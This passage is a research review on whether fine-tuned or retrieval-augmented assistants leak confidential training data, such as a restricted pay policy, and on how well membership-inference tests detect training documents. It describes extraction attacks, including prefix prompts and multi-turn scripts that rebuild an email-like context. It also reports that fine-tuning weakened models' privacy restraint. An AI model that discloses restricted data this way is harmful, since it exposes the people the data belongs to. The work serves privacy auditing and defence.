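| VaultGemma-1B | Planted values | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Enron phone numbers | 33.5% | 73.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
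| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Enron phone numbers | 44.8% | 94.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

With 50 copies, even Gemma-3-1B and VaultGemma-1B reproduced 61.7% and 45.8% of the values, respectively. The Gemma-2-2B results are the clearest evidence that the copies caused this, because the researchers retrained that model on the same 50 values at each level of duplication.

Both experiments tested Llama-3.2-1B with the same size of adapter, but the model almost never reproduced a value from a single copy in the first and did so a third of the time in the second. Training settings probably explain part of the gap. The Enron experiment used a learning rate 20 times higher, so each example could change the weights more. That experiment also has no figure for the untuned models. A number from an email signature may have appeared in other training emails, or in the pretraining data, since the Enron emails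 are public.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) compares extraction of Enron emails before and after fine-tuning, though for a different kind of model that fills in gaps in a text. Extraction from LLaDA-8B was near zero before fine-tuning. After five passes of fine-tuning, the model's precision (the share of its answers that were correct) was between 18% and 35%.

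Noor and colleagues' rates may also be high for an ordinary company assistant, because they trained the model on requests to fill in a missing private value and tested it with the same request. Their results are better evidence about the effect of extra copies than about how often a typical assistant would leak.

In the Munich records, the number of times a name appeared was a weak predictor of how often Llama 3.2 1B produced it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Joining training examples into long sequences can also affect memorization. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that doing so reduced memorization in adapters so much that too little remained to test a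 defence on.

Someone who extracts a phone number doesn't know whether it is correct, but in the Enron experiment, the probability the model assigned to its answer was a good indicator. A randomly chosen correct number had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 91% of the time. An employee could use this only if the company's assistant displayed those probabilities.

### Adapters and paraphrase

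In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter. They trained GPT-2 models for ten passes on scientific papers published after GPT-2's own training. Each model then generated 1,000 texts from an empty prompt, and plagiarism software classified any copying as verbatim, paraphrase or reuse of ideas.

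When the training set contained 20 copies of each sample, the software found paraphrased training text in more than half of the texts from the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small. It found almost no copying of any kind in texts from models fine-tuned with LoRA, whatever the model size or number of copies. When the researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on conversations between patients and doctors, fewer than five of its outputs closely resembled a training example.

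This doesn't make adapters safe for restricted files. Wang and Li gave the models no hint of what to write, whereas the tests in the table supplied the words just before the secret. Every model in that table also used a LoRA adapter. Bob is somewhere between these two cases, because he doesn't have the policy's text but knows what he wants to ask about.

The result for GPT-2 Small is direct evidence of leakage by paraphrase, although that model dates from 2019 and has only 124 million parameters. Plagiarism software also needs a passage to compare, so it would miss a short reply such as "12 percent". Li and colleagues came closer to testing such short replies with MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They removed answer options from questions in the training data and asked the models to restore them. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B restored 20.99% exactly, against 14.22% for the untuned version.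 A search for 30 matching tokens would have found almost nothing, with rates of 0.21% and 0.07%. Some of the improvement in restoring options may come from better medical knowledge.

### A company file and a web page

A model may train on a web page only once, among hundreds of billions of tokens. A company file is part of a much smaller collection, and the model trains on it several times, at the end of training. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for research on memorization, compares models trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. It finds that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, and that models could forget sensitive text when later training didn't include it.

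If the pay policy is 1,000 tokens long and the company trains on 10 million tokens of files, the policy is one part in 10,000 of the data. A web page of the same length in a 500-billion-token training set is one part in 500 million, a share 50,000 times smaller. If the files include forty drafts of the policy and the company trains on them three times, most of the policy's wording appears 120 times in training.

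But memorization won't be 50,000 times greater. *Hubble* concerns models trained from scratch, and fine-tuning often uses settings that change the weights less. Measured rates for ordinary prose also aren't dramatically higher after fine-tuning than after pretraining. With 50-token prompts, Li and colleagues found 50-token matches in 0.22% of cases for their fine-tuned Llama model, while Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found them in 0.74% of the Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had seen in pretraining. The comparison is rough because OLMo is a larger model and Wikipedia is widely copied, but it suggests that the very high rates for repeated phone numbers are a poor guide to how much of a policy's text would leak.

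*SOFT* (2025) reports that after just one pass of full fine-tuning on Pythia-6.9B, statistical tests became much better at detecting whether a text was in the training set. These tests do not recover the text itself.

There is little evidence on company documents. The Enron emails are real corporate correspondence, but they are old and public, and most of these experiments looked for names, addresses and numbers. None of them asked a model about a pay policy or a planned merger. The models are also small. The largest one that either hospital study fine-tuned on private records had 12 billion parameters, and it is unclear how the results extrapolate to larger models. In the Munich records, fine-tuning raised leakage less consistently in the larger models. But Li and colleagues tested two versions of Meditron, a model with extra training on medical texts, and found 30-token matches with clinical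 guidelines in 10.48% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version and 21.78% for the 70-billion one.

### One person's data can expose another's

Companies often retrain a model as new files arrive. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that retraining can expose older data. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. After each tenth of the training, they prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

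Some addresses that the model had seen early in training, but had not produced, became extractable after it trained on other people's addresses. These delayed cases made up as much as a third of the memorization in the researchers' experiments. The main cause was overlapping names. For example, training on one John's address could make another John's extractable. The researchers identified 177 delayed cases, removed text with matching names from the later training data, and repeated that stage of training. The model then produced only 10 of the 177 addresses.

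They also trained ten models on growing shares of the address list. Extraction of addresses from the first tenth of the list rose by as much as 7.5 times when the model trained on the rest as well, although those addresses had not changed. When they deleted the addresses they had extracted and repeated the fine-tuning from the original model, the same prompts produced addresses that had not come out before.

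If Bob's employer tests its model in May and finds no leaks, that result may no longer hold after the model is fine-tuned on the sales team's contact list in June. Borkar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could expose pretraining data in the same way, but the addresses in their experiments came from earlier in the same fine-tuning. Other evidence on pretraining data is mixed. Fine-tuning made five books easier to extract from an instruction-tuned Llama model in *Memorization* (2025), while *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that about 30% of previously extractable code could no longer be extracted after three passes of fine-tuning.

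### Fine-tuning and the privacy of the prompt

Fine-tuning can also affect how a model handles private text it has just received. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to reply to Bob. Retrieval may correctly fetch files that Alice can read and Bob can't. Unless the system also checks Bob's permissions, only the model's training keeps the contents of those files out of the reply.

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) showed in *Privacy Collapse* that harmless-looking training data can weaken this restraint. They wrote 3,000 office requests with two equally useful answers to each. In one set of answers, the assistant asked before looking through emails or files, while in the other it used whatever it had access to, which was appropriate for the job. They fine-tuned six models, five from OpenAI and one from Meta, and tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios in which the model had to decide whether to share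 private information.

The accuracy of models trained on the second set fell by 70.2% on average relative to the original models, and by 98.1% for GPT-4o mini. Models trained on the first set lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. The average drop was smaller, at about 15%, on a separate test of whether models bring up private details from earlier conversations.

The researchers designed that dataset to isolate the effect, so results for existing datasets are a better guide to ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 24.3% after training on conversations about emotional situations, by 17.1% after customer support chats, and by 20.2% after code that printed its internal variables. Training on school math problems had almost no effect. GPT-4.1 mini showed similar drops. None of these datasets came from a company's confidential files, and newer models may react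 differently.

A company could easily miss the change, because the models' scores on a standard safety test moved by at most 2% after training on the emotional conversations or the support chats, and their general knowledge scores held steady or improved. Filtering the training data helped somewhat. Goel and colleagues removed the 10% of emotional conversations that most weakened GPT-4o mini's privacy behavior, according to a measure of the model's internal activity, and its loss in privacy performance shrank from 24.3% to 14.9%.

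## Does retrieval keep the model from answering out of memory?

In a RAG system, retrieved passages often take up most of the prompt, and they change which words the model is likely to produce. Passages that Bob is allowed to read could therefore make the model less likely to reproduce the pay policy, even though the policy is still in its weights. If this effect were strong and reliable, a RAG system installed for other reasons would also give his employer some protection against memorization.

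### Single questions

Early evidence was encouraging. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model whose training data includes the Enron emails. Their targeted attack used 5,000 short prompts of the kind that often come before contact details. The model produced 245 email addresses from its training data without retrieval, but only 2 when the prompt also contained retrieved Wikipedia text. Phone numbers fell from 27 to 2.

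A prefix attack gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training examples and checked whether its output closely resembled the real continuation. The output matched this closely 213 times without retrieval and 70 times with retrieval from the Wikipedia text.

The researchers also tried two simpler additions to the prompt. A protective instruction reduced the phone numbers to 7 but left the email addresses at 252. Fifty tokens of random characters cut the email addresses to 62, about three quarters of the reduction that retrieval achieved, but had almost no effect on the prefix attack, which still produced 211 reconstructions. A good part of retrieval's benefit against the targeted attack may therefore have come from putting any unrelated text in front of a short prompt. Unrelated text is less effective against the prefix attack because that prompt contains a hundred tokens of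 a real email.

Retrieval can also replace one leak with another. When the index contained emails from the web standards body W3C, the model produced only 4 email addresses from its training data, but 20 addresses and 65 phone numbers from the index. In a system with correct permissions, the leak from the index would be harmless, because the index returns only what the user may read.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that RAG may be a safer architecture than a language model alone. But they tested one small model, and each attack was a single prompt and a single reply.

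### Ten-turn conversations

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, examined whether the protection lasts through a conversation. Their test framework, CRELT, tracks which contact details from the training data a RAG system discloses at each turn. They applied it to GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, three open models trained on a public text collection that includes the Enron emails. From those emails they compiled a list of 168,202 addresses and 23,878 phone numbers. The search index held 200,000 Wikipedia passages of 120 words each. A full scan of the source text found nothing from the list, so retrieval could not supply any of those details.

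Each conversation had ten turns. The first message was the opening twelve words of a real Enron email, and the other nine were fixed phrases that lead into contact details. At every turn, the system added two retrieved passages. The model received the conversation so far in one condition and only the current message in the other. The researchers ran 200 conversations per condition and repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

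An address or number counted as a leak only if it exactly matched an entry on the list and appeared nowhere in the model's input at that turn. The second condition was needed because the opening words contained about four real addresses on average, which the model could copy. In the main experiment, between 29% and 53% of all matches were already in the input. The table gives the average number of leaked details per conversation.

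| Model | Conversation history | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Cleared | 0.51 | 0.13 | 74% |
| GPT-J-6B | Kept | 0.91 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Cleared | 1.68 | 0.29 | 83% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Kept | 1.77 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Pythia-12B | Cleared | 1.87 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Pythia-12B | Kept | 1.57 | 1.16 | 26% |

Retrieval reduced disclosure in every row, by 74–83% when the system cleared the conversation history but only 26–38% when it kept the history. Most assistants keep it, because users ask follow-up questions. With retrieval on, keeping the history raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9.

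Keeping only the previous turn didn't reduce disclosure, which was between 104% and 125% of the level with full history. To get the larger reduction, an operator would have to clear the whole conversation after every reply, and the assistant would then lack the context to answer a follow-up question like "And for junior engineers?"

Without retrieval, keeping the conversation history had no consistent effect. It nearly doubled disclosure from GPT-J-6B, made little difference to Pythia-6.9B and slightly lowered the count for Pythia-12B. The decrease for Pythia-12B depends on the counting rule, which excludes addresses that are already in the input. When the system keeps the history, those include any addresses in the first message. Keeping the history seems mainly to undo the protection that retrieval provides.

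Some of the matches could be guesses. Most Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model that sees an employee's name could construct the address without having memorized it. Khaderi and colleagues therefore removed every address that could be built from words in the input or the reply, and keeping the history still multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.4. For phone numbers, they calculated that someone who knew the first six digits and guessed the rest would find a real number 4–7% of the time. The models' numbers were real 21–41% of the time. Most of the phone numbers and email addresses the models produced were still wrong.

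The researchers also tried three scripts that build up context over several turns, including one that first steers the search towards a topic. Retrieval clearly reduced disclosure in 19 of the 27 combinations of model, script and seed, and clearly increased it in none. An index with no sensitive content therefore doesn't appear to help an attacker extract what the model has memorized.

### Why unrelated text can suppress memorized text

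Khaderi and colleagues tested whether the content of the retrieved passages mattered by replacing them with random passages from the same index. With the history cleared, random passages produced 91–99.5% of the reduction that retrieval had produced. With the history kept, they produced 47–78%, but those results were too noisy to separate the effect of the content from that of the extra text.

A likely explanation is that a model recites memorized text most readily when the prompt resembles the text's original surroundings. An encyclopedia passage makes the prompt look less like an email, so an email address becomes a less likely continuation. Earlier turns make it look like an email again, because they contain phrases from emails and the model's own email-like replies. In CRELT, these turns also come after the passages in the prompt, closer to the new message. The researchers didn't test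 this explanation directly. For the two Pythia models, they couldn't rule out that a long history made the output worse in general, which might have produced more accidental matches.

If the explanation is right, retrieval protects memorized text by distracting the model. Permissions don't matter here, since a random article about a Korean university or a river in Norway would work as well as a document Bob is allowed to read. The effect can also disappear when something else in the prompt brings the model back to the subject.

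Khaderi and colleagues used base models because they needed public training data to build their list, which limits how far their results apply. Instruction tuning can greatly reduce recitation, as it did for books in Llama-3.1-405B, so the leak rates in the table are probably too high for a commercial assistant. But it also changes how a model treats the passages in its prompt. A base model continues from them, while an assistant has learned to use them as source material and may ignore irrelevant ones.

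There is some direct evidence that the effect of unrelated text varies between models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Pythia-2.8B repeated the false answer 29% of the time when the question immediately followed the statement, and 93% of the time when 128 tokens of prose about plant cells separated them. The effect was inconsistent in other model families. The same kind of filler lowered the share of false answers by as much as 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral-3 models, which gave the memorized capital more often instead.

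This experiment measured which of two answers the model gave, which is a different task from extracting an email address. But two of the three models in CRELT are Pythia models, so the strong effect of random passages may be partly specific to that family.

### When the filter leaves nothing relevant

When Bob asks about retention bonuses, the permission filter excludes the pay policy. If the search has a relevance threshold, it may return nothing. If it always returns the five best matches, it will return permitted documents instead, such as the holiday policy and a page about training budgets. In either case, the model can reply that it has no answer, or it can answer from memory.

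A permission filter removes the best match when that match is restricted, so it causes this situation on exactly the questions where a leak would matter. Tests of ordinary RAG systems, where the search usually finds the answer, are therefore a poor guide to what Bob will see.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) comes closer. The study gave six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, 125 questions about public facts and short factual statements from a database. In some conditions the statements came from a different question, and in others the prompt said no facts were available. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

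| Facts in the prompt | Model told to use only those facts | Model free to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts from another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The 0.299 comes from a slightly different prompt, which told the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. The stricter prompt also required a particular answer format, so the small difference in the first row means little, but the other differences are much larger.

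Irrelevant facts in the prompt did little to stop a model from answering from memory when it was free to use its own knowledge. With facts from another question in the prompt, it scored 0.551 on questions it could already answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. So if Bob's assistant has memorized the bonus figure, putting the holiday policy in its prompt may not prevent it from answering.

But the models differed a great deal. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with irrelevant facts than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of their score. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which an unrelated passage made six models abandon an answer they had memorized in more than 60% of cases. A company that changes models can't assume that the distraction effect will remain.

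The instruction to use only the supplied facts was much more effective. With no facts in the prompt, it reduced the score from 0.299 to 0.035, and a reworded version reduced it to 0.019. However, the questions were straightforward, and nobody pressed the models after they declined. The experiment shows that the instruction works when the user is cooperative, but it didn't test whether the instruction would withstand persistent questioning like Bob's.

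Assistants also often answer questions they should decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for this behavior, tested 40 combinations of models and settings. On average, they correctly declined 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with a single search. When the model could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%. It dropped significantly in 30 of the combinations and rose significantly in none. Rewriting the query and reordering the results, two common ways of improving a search, together lowered the rate for all 12 models tested. Features that a company adds to help an assistant answer more questions may therefore also lead it to answer more of the questions it should decline.

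If the documents don't support an answer, the model may also have made it up. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compares giving an assistant a record of its past conversations with a user through either retrieval or a fine-tuned adapter. When the researchers asked about subjects that had never come up, the retrieval system declined to answer 99% of the time and the adapter 8.7%. The adapter typically described, with confidence, a conversation that never happened. Giving it the same instruction to decline that the retrieval system had raised its rate to 53.3%.

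Retrieval has an advantage here because the search produces a similarity score, and a low score is a clear sign that nothing relevant exists. The model's weights provide no comparable signal. The adapter's training data also contained no examples where declining was the right response.

If Bob's employer has trained an adapter on its files, Bob might get the real figure of 12 percent or a made-up 8 percent, in the same confident tone. The false answers make a leak less useful to him, but he could recognize the real figure if a colleague has mentioned a rough amount.

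When the search finds nothing relevant, an operator can prevent an answer from memory by not calling the model. Ordinary code can check whether any permitted chunk passed the relevance threshold and return a fixed reply if none did. However, this also refuses general requests that need no documents, such as help with an email. The check doesn't help with weak matches. A page that mentions senior engineers and annual budgets but not bonuses could pass the threshold, and the model would then receive Bob's question as usual.

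### When a permitted document contradicts the model's memory

Sometimes the filter leaves a document whose answer to the question differs from the one the model memorized. Suppose Bob is allowed to read an old recruitment leaflet that gives the retention bonus as 10 percent, but the model has memorized the current figure of 12 percent. Most experiments on context and memory test conflicts of this kind.

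Jeripity Venkata tested five models with 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and added a one-sentence false answer to each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. On this evidence, Bob would almost always get the leaflet's figure of 10 percent, which is wrong but discloses nothing.

The result changed when a model had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed the contradicting statement 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Both kept their original answers more often for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. GPT-5.5 accepted the false statement for 94.6% of the least-known subjects and 71.0% of the best-known.

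If the assistant has told Bob "12 percent" once, it may therefore repeat the figure even after a later search retrieves the leaflet. A figure that appeared in forty drafts of the policy might also persist more than one that appeared once. CRELT found that history weakens the effect of retrieval in base models that recite text. This experiment suggests the same of current assistants that answer questions, although the cause may be different.

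Instructions had the largest effect. On a subset of 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, and all five followed the document almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time. The document had not erased the memorized answers, since the same models returned to them when the instruction allowed it.

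In these tests, the instruction was part of the user's message, and there was no system prompt from an operator. So the tests don't show what a model does when the operator tells it to use only the retrieved files and Bob asks for its best estimate anyway.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had less success with instructions. They told models to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage using only that passage. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the contradiction was implausible than when there was no contradiction.

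Differences in the passages probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Jeripity Venkata usually replaced one plausible name with another, while Sun and colleagues deliberately included absurd claims, such as that a dance party made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model may answer from memory when a document looks wrong, even if the operator has instructed it not to. Company documents are rarely as strange as the Phobos claim, but an out-of-date file could look wrong to a model trained on the newer version.

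A plausible document can instead override the model's memory. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% if the passage convincingly contradicted it. So the leaflet might keep the model from giving Bob the memorized figure even if he asked it to disregard the leaflet.

These rates depend on details that a company may not think to test. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a question could shift the rate at which a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models generally relied on memory more. Further training after pretraining reduced that reliance by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3. If Bob's employer tests one model with one set of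 questions, the result may not hold for differently worded questions or for the model it installs next year.

### Telling where an answer came from

When the assistant tells Bob "12 percent", an administrator would want to know whether the figure came from the prompt or from the model's memory. The administrator can settle the simplest cases with the system's logs. If a permitted chunk in the prompt contained the figure, Bob was entitled to it, even if the model had also memorized it. If the figure was not in the prompt, the model must have recalled, calculated or guessed it.

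Longer answers are harder to check because they can combine a permitted document with remembered details and paraphrase both. The wording of an answer doesn't reveal its source either. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document was also in the training data, a model can write the same faithful-looking text whether it reads the document or recalls it.

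Yu and colleagues compared the model's internal activity with and without the document in the prompt. Across nine open models, this comparison ranked a document from the training data above a new one 71–95% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached only 55–60%. But the test is about whether a document was in the training data, and Yu and colleagues stress that it can't certify which source a particular answer used. It also failed on a second benchmark. In the main experiment, the training documents were from before March 2017 and the new ones from after February 2018, so the method may partly detect the age of a text.

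Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to classify individual answers by whether they came from the model's memory or from the text it was given. They built examples with only one available source. If a model already knew a name, they removed it from a Wikipedia passage so the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left it in so the model had to read it. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered.

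On three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best classifiers scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the passage's text scored about 0.65 to 0.67. On two other sets of questions, the method was 92–99% accurate. It requires access to a model's internal activity, which a company has if it runs an open-weight model itself but usually not if it pays for a commercial one.

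Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms if answers from memory were rare. Suppose it misclassifies 4% of answers from memory and 4% of all other answers, and 100 of an assistant's 10,000 answers come from memory. It would catch 96 of those, but it would also flag 396 of the other 9,900. Answers from memory are also usually harmless. If Bob asks for the capital of France, the model will probably recall it, and the classifier can't distinguish that from recalling the pay policy.

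The administrator could also ask the assistant where it got its answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question. After each model answered, they altered its cache, which stores intermediate results from text the model has already processed. They then asked the model whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

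Removing the document from the cache or replacing it with another never changed the reply. The researchers then copied in the cached results for the question and answer from a second run, which had the same question and answer but a different document. The reply then matched the second run in every case. The model's account of its source therefore depends on information cached while it was answering, and it isn't simply checking the answer against the document afterwards.

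This makes the model's account of its source more informative than a guess, but not reliable. In two of the models, the researchers could reverse nearly every report by adjusting the cached results, without changing the answer. Their questions were also easy to classify, because the document either contained the answer or plainly didn't. When both the document and the model's memory contained "Paris", the models named the document, but the experiment doesn't show which source they had used. If the assistant tells an administrator that its 12 percent figure came from a file Bob may read, the administrator can open the file and check whether the figure is there.

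## Can anyone tell whether a restricted document was in the training data?

A company that fine-tuned its own model can tell whether a restricted document was in the fine-tuning data by checking its list of training files, if it kept one. A publisher that suspects a commercial model was trained on its novels has no such list, and neither does a company that bought a fine-tuned model from a vendor. They have to work it out from the model's behavior.

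Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the test to classifiers trained through commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

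The tester needs the text in question and usually the probability the model assigned to each token in it. Bob has neither, so these tests are mostly tools for auditors and rights holders.

### From a loss to a verdict

Training on a text makes the model better at predicting it. The tester measures this with the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text well:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

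Each p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens. A low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because some texts are easy to predict. An unseen pay policy full of stock legal phrases might have a lower loss than an unusual poem from the training data.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest methods, corrects for this with reference models, which are trained in the same way as the model under test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained each reference model on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of the models had therefore trained on any given text. The tester compares the losses of the two groups on that text and calculates

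ratio = P(observed loss | trained with the text) / P(observed loss | trained without it)

Suppose reference models that trained on the pay policy have an average loss of 2.30 on it, those that didn't train on it average 2.50, and the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the company's model has a loss of 2.35, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the policy as if it didn't. The tester classifies the policy as a member of the training data if this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

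Few testers can afford to train dozens of language models. Many methods therefore use a single reference model, such as an earlier version of the tested model, and subtract its loss on the text from the tested model's loss. Others use no reference model and either adjust the loss for how well the text compresses or use only the tokens to which the tested model assigned the lowest probabilities.

### How often an alarm is right

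The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. A higher threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarize the trade-off as the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

An auditor also needs to know how likely an alarm is to be right, which depends on m, the share of the tested documents that are members:

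share of alarms that are right = (TPR × m) / (TPR × m + FPR × (1 − m))

Suppose a test catches 20% of members (documents that were in the training data) at a 1% false positive rate, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 documents, of which 5% are members. It flags 100 of the 500 members and 95 of the 9,500 non-members, so only about 51% of the flagged documents are members. If half of the 10,000 documents were members, about 95% of the flagged documents would be members. The auditor usually doesn't know the share of members, since finding it is part of the test's purpose.

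The same test misses 400 members. A document it doesn't flag still has a 4.1% chance of being a member, compared with 5% before the test, so a negative result is almost no evidence that the document was absent.

### Why early results looked better than they were

Early attacks on language models often did well on WikiMIA, a benchmark that uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. But the newer articles also cover newer events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Das and colleagues used a classifier that only counted the words in each article, without access to any language model. It identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best attack proposed on that benchmark.

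Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured the effect of dates. They ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, drawing members and non-members from the same public collection. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. Replacing the Wikipedia non-members with articles created since August 2023 raised the best attack's AUC on the largest model from 0.579 to 0.796. The newer articles shared 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, while non-members from the original period shared more than 30%.

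Later benchmarks try to remove such differences. Wang and colleagues test a model saved partway through training. The texts it has already processed are members, and because developers shuffle the training data, the texts still to come are non-members of the same kind. None of six published attacks did significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared documents that were in the training data with documents that were not, matching the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. Curated math problems were much easier to detect than other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, so a high score on a poorly matched benchmark is weak evidence that an attack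 can detect training data.

### What stronger tests achieve

These attacks might have failed because they were weak, so Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. In ordinary conditions, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the attack beat chance, but its AUC peaked at 0.699 on an 85-million-parameter model and was only 0.553 on the largest. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Many verdicts on individual texts could flip if the training data came in a different order.

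Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best controlled evidence on real documents in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, whose data and data order are public. Into the training data they inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched on type, length and difficulty. The original model was an almost ideal reference because it had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions.

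In 85.4% of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the one inserted once into the training data gained more probability than its partner. But the effect varied so much between documents that the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%. Short, formulaic posts from question-and-answer sites were the easiest to identify. After further training as a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

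Fine-tuned models are much more exposed to membership tests, partly because the tester can often use the original model as the reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that uses only the tokens the fine-tuned model would have guessed wrong. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the correct token in some of these positions and lowers it in others, and the test divides the total increase by the total decrease. If the document was in the fine-tuning data, the increases tend to outweigh the decreases.

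The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The last column applies the formula above to a collection in which 5% of the documents are members.

| Study | Model and training | Members caught | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, one copy, no reference model | At most 1.6% | At most 8% |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, one copy, near-ideal reference | 3.8% | 17% |
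| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B, eight copies, near-ideal reference | 79% | 81% |
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, all weights fine-tuned on news articles | 82.6% | 81% |
| Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, LoRA adapter, same articles | 1.5% | 7% |
| Ilić and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, all weights fine-tuned on the same articles | 99.0% | 84% |
| Ilić and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, LoRA adapter, same articles | 17.6% | 48% |

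The eight-copy result is approximate because it comes from about 100 pairs of scientific papers. Even so, a pay policy that a company used once to train an adapter would probably be hard to detect. Detection might be easy if the policy appeared in many drafts, or if the company used it to fine-tune all of a model's weights.

### What the verdict leaves open

A test can correctly identify a text as training data even when the text would be very hard to extract. It can detect a slight rise in probability across hundreds of tokens that is far too small to make the model reproduce them. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, and 713 of them were. They estimated that even the easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model was small and had trained on each text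 only once, so the gap between detection and extraction may be narrower for a large model or a repeated document.

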